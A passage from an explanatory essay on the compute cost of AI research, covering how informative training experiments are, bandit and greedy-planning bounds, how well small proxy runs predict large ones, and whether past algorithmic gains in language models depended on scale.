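Adapting takes time, however, because each run has to wait for the one before it. A laboratory could instead test 31 evenly spaced settings at once, then another 31 within the range that remains. That takes 62 runs instead of 10, but only two rounds.

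If only one of 1,024 unrelated ideas works, a run must test many of them together to rule out half. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 runs on average, and the first run gives only about a hundredth of a bit of information. Combining ideas in one run helps only if bad changes don't hide the benefit of good ones, and in AI training they often could.

Real training runs return a loss, a continuous number with noise in it, so one run may provide much more than 1 bit or much less. For bell-shaped uncertainty and noise, a formula that Chaloner and Verdinelli give for linear models reduces to

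information from m runs = ½ · log₂(1 + m·τ²/σ²)

where τ is the spread of effects that the researcher thinks plausible and σ is the noise in a single run.

| Noise compared with the spread of plausible effects | Information from one run | Runs needed for 10 bits at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.3 bits | 3 to 4 |
| Equal | 0.5 bits | 20 |
| Ten times | 0.007 bits | about 1,400 |

Repeating the same measurement soon yields little new information. When noise and spread are equal, it takes 3 runs to gain 1 bit, 15 to gain 2 and 63 to gain 3. Reducing the noise helps more, since halving σ gains as much information as quadrupling the number of runs. A researcher can sometimes do this with almost no extra compute, for example by training both versions from the same starting values on the same data in the same order, so that some of the random variation cancels out.

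### Close contests

Most comparisons in AI research are between options that are nearly as good as each other. Statisticians study such comparisons as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which each trial of an option gives a noisy reward and the experimenter wants to find the best option in as few trials as possible.

The cost of a close contest follows from how averages behave. The average of m runs has an error of about σ/√m, and the difference between two such averages has an error of σ·√(2/m). If the true gap between the options is Δ, making the gap twice as large as the error takes

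m = 8σ²/Δ² runs of each option

and the better option then comes out ahead about 98% of the time. If the gap equals the noise, that is 8 runs of each. At half the noise it is 32, and at a tenth it is 800.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that to find an option within ε of the best out of n, with at most a δ chance of error, any strategy needs at least on the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) trials. Earlier work had already found a strategy that matches this limit up to a constant factor.

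Good strategy still saves many runs when the gaps are unequal. As *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) explains, the known limits on the number of runs needed are roughly a sum over the options of 1/gap². Suppose the best of 100 options leads one rival by a tenth of the noise and the other 98 by the full noise. Testing all of them equally until the best two can be told apart takes 100 × 800 = 80,000 runs. Dropping the 98 weak options after 8 runs each takes about 2,400 in total, less than a thirtieth as many, though guarding against dropping the best option by bad luck would take somewhat more. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) derives the exact best proportions of runs and shows that the true minimum is more complicated than a simple sum.

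The largest saving may come from not determining which of two nearly equal options is better. Two-thirds of those 2,400 runs go to separating a pair that differs by a tenth of the noise. A researcher who thinks that difference is too small to justify the compute can pick either one. Under the (n/ε²) limit, accepting an option five times further from the best likewise cuts the number of runs 25-fold.

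Prior knowledge can remove options from the list, which reduces n. Knowing how the options are related can help even more. Suppose the options are 1,000 mixtures of the same 10 data sources, and the benefit of a mixture is a weighted sum of the proportions of its sources. Each run then gives information about every mixture, and the researcher has to learn only 10 numbers. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) covers this case, but its lower bound still depends on the noise and the squared gaps.

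Even knowing exactly how good the options are doesn't remove the gap if the researcher doesn't know which is which. Mannor and Tsitsiklis study this case too, and a version with two options is easy to work out. If the options differ by a tenth of the noise, moving from even odds to 99% confidence takes about 920 runs. A researcher who starts out 90% sure of the right option needs about 480, and one who starts out 90% sure of the wrong option needs about 1,360. Research taste can therefore roughly halve the number of runs needed to tell two similar options apart, and misplaced confidence can raise it by about half.

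### Planning several runs ahead

So far the researcher has picked each run for its immediate benefit. A smarter researcher might plan further ahead, choosing a run that gains less now in order to gain more later. Golovin and Krause show that in a large class of problems, planning ahead like this can't gain very much.

Their condition, called adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns. Write Δ(e | ψ) for the expected benefit of adding run e after seeing the results ψ. The condition is that

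Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more

In other words, a run is never worth more later than it would have been earlier. This holds for ruling out hypotheses when the answers contain no noise, because a test can eliminate only hypotheses that remain. Golovin and Krause also require that no run has a negative expected benefit.

Under these conditions, a greedy rule that always picks the run with the highest expected benefit gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value that the best possible plan gets from the same number of runs. Suppose the best plan uses k runs. At any point, adding all k of them to the greedy rule's runs would close the gap between the two totals. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy rule picks a run at least that good, so after k runs the remaining gap is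 at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

The deepest planner in the world can therefore get at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6 times, as much from a fixed number of runs as someone who looks one step ahead. A laboratory can also make up the difference with compute. The general guarantee is

greedy value after ℓ runs ≥ (1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk))) × best possible value after k runs

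where α is 1 if every greedy pick is the best available, and 2 if a pick may be only half as good. With α = 1, twice the runs guarantee 86% of the best plan's value and three times the runs guarantee 95%. With α = 2, the guarantee falls to 39%, and doubling the runs restores it to 63%. A researcher who misjudges the benefit of runs by a known factor thus needs at most that factor more runs to get the same guarantee.

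The figure of 1.6 compares two researchers with the same beliefs and the same list of possible runs. A researcher with better information about which ideas work can gain far more than that, up to the hit-rate ceiling. The figure also applies only to a fixed budget. When the aim is to keep running experiments until the answer is certain, the guarantee is much weaker. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the worst case it permits is that the greedy rule needs more than 60 times as many runs as the best plan. In the learning-rate example, however, the greedy rule is to keep halving the range, and no plan can beat it.

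The assumption of diminishing returns fails when experiments are worth more together than apart. Suppose that of 100 possible changes to a training recipe, only two help, and only when combined. Testing changes one at a time finds nothing, and there are 4,950 pairs to try. Golovin and Krause construct extreme cases, which they compare to treasure hunts, where many results must be combined to locate the prize. They prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can come close to the best plan in such cases, even with a larger budget. Real research has milder versions of this problem. For example, a better measuring tool may improve nothing by itself but make the next hundred runs more informative, and a one-step score would not count that benefit.

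Some methods plan ahead. Rainforth and colleagues describe a neural network trained on thousands of simulated experiments to choose the next run after any sequence of results. In tests, it has chosen better experiments than greedy methods, partly because it plans ahead and partly because it avoids approximations that greedy methods need. Training such a network requires a good simulator of the experiments, which is hard to obtain in AI research.

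### When the model of the problem is wrong

All these scores depend on the researcher's model of how experiments behave. Suppose a researcher assumes that a language model's error changes in a straight line as the share of computer code in its training data rises. Under that assumption, the most informative experiments are always at the extremes, no code and all code. If the best share is actually 30%, the method will keep testing the two ends and never find it. Rainforth and colleagues give the straight line as an extreme example of a known failure, in which the method gets stuck on similar experiments because it has no way to account for errors in the researcher's model.

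An experienced researcher would probably try something in the middle, to check. This is a sensible use of compute, but the formal score would count it as a waste. Rainforth and colleagues say that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. They add that data chosen to answer one question may be poorly suited to others, which matters in a laboratory that reuses old results.

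Scoring an experiment can also take a lot of computation. The formula uses the overall probability of each simulated result, which is an average over all the hypotheses, so the standard method runs one simulation inside another. Cutting its error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much computation. With newer methods, it takes about 100 times as much, and *Action-BED* (2026) proposes scores tied to a particular task that need only one layer of estimation. For AI research, the harder problem is predicting the results at all. If the only accurate way to predict a training run is to do it, scoring the options takes more computation than testing them.

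This may be why formal methods have changed ordinary research less than their mathematics would suggest. In 1995, Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one case in which scientists had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a real experiment. When they examined some completed experiments, ordinary designs were sometimes already close to the best possible. Rainforth and colleagues list successes in psychology, physics and engineering since then but still describe uptake as modest.

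### Ideas that are not on the list

A deeper limitation is that every bound here assumes a fixed list of options, which open-ended research doesn't have. Much of a good researcher's skill lies in thinking of things to try, and the bounds don't limit the gains from that.

In the earlier example, 5 of the 100 ideas were good, so a researcher with perfect judgement and 20 runs would find all 5. If a better source of proposals made 25 of the 100 good, a laboratory choosing 20 at random would also find 5 on average, and one choosing perfectly would find 20. Better proposals raise both the hit rate of a careless chooser and the number of good ideas available to a careful one, whereas better choice can add nothing more once all the good ideas have been picked.

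Bayesian methods have particular difficulty with hypotheses that nobody has thought of. They update each hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by how well it predicted the result, and a hypothesis nobody has thought of has a prior of zero, which no experiment can raise. A researcher may notice that a result fits none of the existing hypotheses and think of a new one, which is one of the most useful things an experiment can lead to. Expected information gain leaves out this benefit because it covers only hypotheses already on the list.

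New ideas still need testing and are subject to the same noise limits, but an idea with a large effect takes much less compute to confirm. If the noise in a run is 1 log point, an idea that saves 1 point takes about 8 runs of each version to confirm, while one that saves 10 points shows up clearly in a single run of each version. A researcher who proposes 10-point ideas gains ten times as much from each one that works and uses an eighth of the compute to confirm it.

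## How well do small runs predict large ones?

In the calculations so far, every run tests an idea directly. In practice, most are proxy runs, which test the idea on a small model to predict its effect on a large one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that if data grows in step with model size, one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. How much of this compute a laboratory can save depends on how often its small runs wrongly predict the results of large ones.

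### Fitting and extending the curve

To forecast a large run, researchers train a ladder of small models, with several sizes and several amounts of data, and fit a scaling law to their losses. The most widely used form replaces the single compute term with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L and E are still the loss and its floor. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. For example, if α is 1/3, multiplying the number of parameters by eight halves the second term.

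A computer finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses. A careful researcher checks the fitted formula against a somewhat larger run left out of the fit, then plugs in the planned model's N and D to predict its loss. Comparing two recipes requires a separate ladder of runs for each.

Fitting error grows with the distance of the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the loss above the floor falls along a straight line as compute grows, so a small error in the slope moves the far end a long way. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that this part of the uncertainty widens with the logarithm of the distance. For a line through m runs with noise σ, the standard formula is

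forecast error = σ · √(1/m + (x − x̄)²/S)

where x is the logarithm of the target's compute, x̄ is the average for the ladder, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the ladder's runs from that average. Take four runs that use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute. The error is 1.2σ for a target ten times larger than the biggest run, 2.1σ for one a thousand times larger, and 2.5σ for one ten thousand times larger. If the researcher instead spaces the four runs evenly between 100 and 1,000 units, the last error rises to 6.1σ, and the ladder costs 60% more.

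That formula assumes the researcher knows the floor, which is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of runs between 4 and 34 million parameters, the curves agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. Far enough beyond the data, each forecast is close to its estimated floor, so a comparison of two forecasts is only as reliable as those estimates.

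Prediction accuracy also depends on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to lower-compute runs and tested them on 112 higher-compute ones. A formula in which model size and data interact had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter that of the standard form above. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that a conventional law fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters predicted too low a loss for larger models.

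Forecasts can be very close if the formula is well chosen. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports an average error of 0.33% on runs beyond its fitted range. But even an error this small can hide a useful improvement. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.7, and its loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−1/6), where C is compute. An error of 0.33% in the loss corresponds to about 13 log points of compute, several times what a typical good idea saves. Comparing two recipes on the same ladder is more accurate, because some errors affect both forecasts equally and cancel out.

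### How faulty small runs misdirected large ones

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably as compute grows over many orders of magnitude. From their curves, they concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should instead grow at the same rate, each rising about 3.2-fold for a tenfold increase in compute.

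Lourie and colleagues recount that developers who followed the first rule trained their models on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to experimental details that matter most in small models, including how each team counted parameters, how slowly it raised the learning rate at the start of training, and whether it tuned the settings separately for each model size.

Such an error does more harm at larger scales. A developer who starts with the right balance of model size and data, then follows the 2020 rule through a 300-fold increase in compute, trains a model about four times too large on about a quarter of the ideal amount of data. If α and β are both 1/3, the model's loss above the floor is 11% higher than necessary. A balanced model would reach the same loss with 54% of the compute.

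Developers have also predicted some large runs accurately from small ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But in cases like these, the developer trains only one large model, so an accurate forecast for the chosen recipe doesn't show that a rejected recipe would have done worse.

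### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also trained the rejected options. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random starts for each combination. They scored the resulting 1,050 models on ten multiple-choice tests. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that scored better with small models also scored better at 1 billion parameters.

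Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would be better at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Each of these small runs takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Eight ways of fitting curves across several sizes did no better for the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues infer that few datasets overtook others, although the measured trends often crossed and noise makes real crossings hard to identify.

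The accuracy of these predictions depended heavily on the metric. Small models can rarely write a correct program, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about which dataset was better by counting correct answers on two programming tests. When they instead measured the probability the small model gave to the correct answer, they could pick the better dataset about 80% of the time. On several tests, this metric identified the better dataset more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the target model's compute. It didn't help with two mathematics tests.

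Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a company would tune the settings to the data it chose. They compared 23 datasets and tuned each large model separately. In one comparison of similar datasets, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate changed which of the two datasets looked better.

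A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why. With learning rate η, the loss changes by about

−η·g + ½·η²·h

where g measures how well the dataset pushes the parameters in a useful direction and h measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose g is 3 and h is 40 for one dataset, and 2 and 10 for another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.028 and the second by 0.020. At 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.10 and the second by 0.15. A very small learning rate makes the h term negligible, so the ranking depends on the data's direction alone.

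Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This raised the correlation between the small and large models' rankings from below 0.75 to above 0.92. If the scores are bell-shaped, that means ranking about 88% of pairs correctly instead of 78%, which nearly halves the number of wrongly ranked pairs with no extra compute. The change can also prevent large mistakes. With standard learning rates, even the best of the small models' top few picks sometimes had a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset's.

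Both teams stopped at about 1 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. Wang and colleagues needed more than 20,000 training runs even for that, which shows why nobody has published such a test with much larger models.

### From loss to useful abilities

Users care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

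Measurement choices could also reverse a conclusion. On one question-answering test, one training dataset looked better when researchers measured the models' loss on web text, and another looked better when they measured it on computer code. But some irregular results may have come from weak experiments. On a yes-or-no reading test, the trend disappeared in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it was visible in another set with a wider range.

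Researchers who keep the training data fixed can avoid much of this problem. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, so a change to the network that lowers the loss is probably a real improvement. When the data changes, equal loss no longer implies similar abilities, and researchers must predict each ability separately.

### Reinforcement learning

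After a model has learned from text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, called the reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a scaling law for this stage. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

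R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

R₀ is the reward at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and s sets the curve's steepness. A fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a second model, a fit to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

These extrapolations are much shorter than the ten-thousandfold one for GPT-4, and they predict the rest of the same run instead of a larger model's run. They are still valuable because some methods that lead early have a lower ceiling. But *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that researchers can't estimate the ceiling reliably unless the run is long enough to approach it.

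*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, fitted two RL runs with both an S-shaped curve and a curve that rises without a ceiling. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, one kept rising and the other levelled off. Better curve-fitting may not solve this. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast RL rewards better than the best curve-fitting method, scoring 0.43 to its 0.13, but neither approach could reliably identify failing runs in advance.

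Smaller models can substitute for larger ones in some RL experiments. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) removed many of the component networks from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that the reduced models' rewards still rose as the original's did, with a closer match when more components remained. Such models are useful for reproducing a fault with less compute. Using smaller models to choose between training methods is harder. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight methods in about 240 runs, and the rankings changed between model sizes even though the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

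### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a proxy run uses 1% of the compute of a full run and correctly picks the better of two recipes 80% of the time. The laboratory has at least 1,000 recipes to try and enough compute for ten full runs. The recipes' savings follow a bell curve with a spread of 2 log points, and a full run reveals a recipe's saving exactly.

If scores are normally distributed, the share of pairs ranked correctly is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the proxy result and the true saving. If 80% of pairs are ranked correctly, r is 0.81. The best of 10 random recipes is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Choosing by the proxy result instead of the true saving keeps a fraction r of that advantage, so at 80% accuracy the recipe that looks best out of 1,000 is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above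 the mean.

| Plan | Proxy runs | Full runs | Saving over an average recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs only | 0 | 10 | 3.1 log points |
| Proxies only | 1,000 | 0 | 5.2 log points |
| Proxies, then full runs of the top five | 500 | 5 | 5.7 log points |

Proxies beat full runs here as long as they rank more than about 66% of pairs correctly. Full runs become more valuable when ideas are scarce. With only 100 recipes, testing all of them by proxy saves 4.1 log points and uses a tenth of the budget. Using the rest for full runs of the best nine raises the saving to about 4.9, close to the 5.0 possible with perfect judgement.

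Improving the proxies can help more than adding full-size checks. If their accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, roughly the improvement Wang and colleagues got from lower learning rates, the proxies-only plan saves 6.0 log points, more than the two-stage plan with the original proxies. This calculation assumes that the proxies' mistakes are independent. If a whole class of ideas looks worse on small models than it would on large ones, testing more of those ideas on small models won't correct the mistake.

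### What the designer controls and what noise fixes

Skill may matter most in tuning models at each size. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size. With 16 they still couldn't fit one reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. By their compute ratios, trying 256 settings at each of the four smallest sizes takes only about a third of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. Theory can reduce the search by suggesting settings that carry over from small models to large ones.

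Lourie and colleagues then used the method to test whether the layers that keep a network's internal values stable should come before or after its main operations. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used less compute than five 1-billion-parameter runs. But when they fitted a separate floor for each design, "after" eventually did better on the extrapolated curves. They gave more weight to the results near their data and to "before" being easier to tune. That was sensible, but they made the judgement already knowing the accepted answer.

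A designer has less control over random variation. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, runs that differed only in their random start had final losses with a spread of 0.006. If a small model's loss is 1.3 above the floor and follows the same C^(−1/6) law as before, that spread is equivalent to nearly 3 log points of compute. Confirming an idea that saves 3 log points would then take about eight runs of each version, unless the designer can make some of the variation cancel out. The large runs vary too. In *DataDecide*, the test accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied by up to 2 percentage points between random starts, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes appear to misjudge a close pair.

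Repeating small runs reduces noise, but it can't show how a ranking will change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how many times to reuse a limited dataset. At 35 million parameters, 36 passes through the data gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million, 24 passes gave the lower loss by 0.139, more than twenty times the random spread just mentioned. Measuring the smaller models more precisely would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong choice for the larger ones. They had to train the larger models to find out that the ranking reversed.

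## Do the most valuable ideas show themselves only at large scale?

A laboratory can tolerate a wrong choice about how often to reuse its data, but it would lose far more if the ranking of its best ideas also changed with the size of the run. A scale-dependent innovation is a change to training whose benefit grows, shrinks or reverses as runs get larger. If the most valuable ideas are of this kind and look useless in small runs, even the most skilled researchers will need large runs to identify them. In that case, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic specification, which counts only near-frontier experiments, is the right one.

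Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas. If small runs give at least a hint of which are good, it can test all of them at 0.01% of a frontier run's compute, then the best 20 at 1% and the best two at 10%. Together these tests take half the compute of one frontier run. If good ideas look no different from bad ones below 10% of frontier scale, the laboratory has to test all 1,000 at that scale, which takes the compute of 100 frontier runs.

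### An idea that loses small and wins large

The reducible error is the part of the loss above the floor. Suppose a baseline's reducible error is C^(−0.050), where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run, and a variant's is 1.1 × C^(−0.055). The variant starts 10% worse but improves slightly faster as compute grows. The curves cross where C^0.005 = 1.1, so the variant overtakes the baseline at 1.1^200, or about 190 million, times the compute of the smallest run.

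| Compute | Variant's error compared with the baseline's | Compute the variant needs to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% higher | 5.7 times as much |
| 1,000 | 6.3% higher | 3.0 times |
| 1 million | 2.7% higher | 1.6 times |
| 190 million | equal | equal |
| 10 billion | 2.0% lower | 0.70 times |
| 1 trillion | 4.2% lower | 0.46 times |

A researcher who compares the two recipes at one small size will reject the variant, but one who trains each recipe at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units and fits a line could notice that the variant's line is steeper. The measured difference between the slopes then has an error of about 0.27σ, where σ is the random variation in a run as a fraction of its reducible error. The true difference is 0.005, which is at least twice that error if σ is below about 0.9%. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* reports a spread of 0.006 between random starts, or about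 0.5% of a reducible error of 1.3, so a careful researcher would probably see the difference. Both sets of runs together take about 2,200 units, roughly a thousandth of 1% of a single run at the size where the lines cross.

Predicting where the curves cross is much harder. With 0.5% noise, an error of one standard deviation in the slopes moves the estimated crossing to about 8 million or 40 billion units, depending on the direction of the error. Poor tuning adds errors that more repetitions won't remove. The small runs can show that the variant is worth a bigger test, but not whether it will help the laboratory's next model.

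### Where past efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the ideas responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, including older ones. For each swap, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

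Most components made less than a twofold difference. The tested changes included the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Together, all the changes saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped considerably.

To explain the rest of the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The fitted curves for reducible error were

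Transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

where C is now the number of arithmetic operations in training. A Transformer with its main post-2017 components removed had an exponent of −0.089, so those components helped by similar amounts at every size tested. The LSTM's flatter curve means that the Transformer's advantage keeps growing.

The extrapolated saving is 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

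The 3,360 figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from tiny runs across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total can be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But in all of their sensitivity tests, the two changes still account for most of the gain.

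Some of what people call algorithmic progress therefore came from applying old ideas in larger runs. If runs had stopped growing after 2017, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have stopped growing too. A laboratory with fixed hardware can't rely on ever-larger runs, so historical rates of algorithmic progress probably overstate what its researchers could achieve.

The Transformer's advantage was visible even in small runs. In the smallest comparison, it matched the LSTM with about an eighth of the compute. If the two fitted curves are extended downwards, they cross near 10^13 operations, a thousandth of the compute in the smallest runs used in the fits. A researcher comparing the designs at any practical size would have picked the right one but badly underestimated how much compute it would save. That researcher would have needed a well-built Transformer, though, and Gundlach and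 colleagues benefited from years of experience with tuning them.

The corrected balance of model size and data looks more like the worked example. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the correction saves almost no compute for runs of 10^19 operations, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake wasted little compute until runs became huge, and because exposing it took many expensive runs. But much of the mistake came from flaws in the Kaplan team's small runs, so more careful small experiments might have exposed it earlier.

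Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated scale dependence. They assumed a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the saving at sevenfold for 10^22 operations and the other at twentyfold for 10^20.

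### Better data

New network designs and training rules may account for only a minority of progress. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI guesses that software now cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI attributes most of the improvement to better data and much of the rest to scale dependence. It draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) and on the move from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills developers want.

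Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, compared gains from data and training recipes by combining published recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 relative to the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which may favour the kind of text that recent datasets select, and their runs were too small to show most scale-dependent gains.

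If data matters this much, skilled researchers have more room to save compute, since small runs rank datasets fairly well. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many improvements to data just by testing them. But small runs can also make a dataset look better than it is at large scale. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. Epoch AI recounts that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a laboratory that relies on its small runs will waste large runs on such ideas.

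### The compute behind past discoveries

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". He attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to compute-dependent ideas, whose benefits appear mainly in large runs, and the rest to compute-independent ideas, which help at every size.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the essay, makes a weaker claim about discovery. It classifies an idea by where researchers confirm and fully realise its benefits, and notes that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments. Its estimate for the Transformer comes from such experiments. In the original 2017 work on translation, the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train and matched or beat a rival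 model that took 7.7 × 10^19, more than 20 times as many. The largest training runs now take about 10^26 operations, some 30 million times as many as that Transformer.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models at two sizes. Three compute-independent ideas together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The compute-dependent ideas made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline. That matches the worked example, but two sizes are too few to show whether these ideas would beat the baseline in still larger models.

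Some benefits that appear only at scale don't require a large run to predict. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a model uses to keep track of earlier text. Small models had memory to spare, so the change seemed to offer little. But a researcher can calculate the saving for a large model from its dimensions, without training it, and needs an experiment only to measure the effect on the quality of its answers.

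Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute that researchers reported using to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. Some examples:

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments | Share of a 10^26-operation run |
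|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.00004% |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 0.0001% |
| Corrected balance of size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 0.16% |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 0.39% |

Nine of the 36 entries took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and so needed no full training runs. Some still needed hundreds of chips for a short time, and two needed more than a thousand. The remaining entries sum to about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 1.5% of one frontier run today. Even if researchers used a hundred times as much computation on failed ideas and unreported trials, the total would equal only one and a half such runs.

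Reported compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the median innovation will take 10^24 operations by 2028, excluding innovations that take almost none. This is evidence that researchers use more compute when they have it, but only weak evidence that they need it. The estimates also exclude most of the later work that confirmed each idea in larger models, which may have used much more compute than the original experiments.

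### Muon's route to large models

Many ideas fail to carry over for reasons other than size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues at Google re-tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mainly minor changes or came from researchers who had used the same codebase. The models had only a few hundred million parameters, so the original gains had probably depended on details of code and tuning. When an idea that looked promising in a small run fails in a large one, its earlier gain may also have depended on such details.

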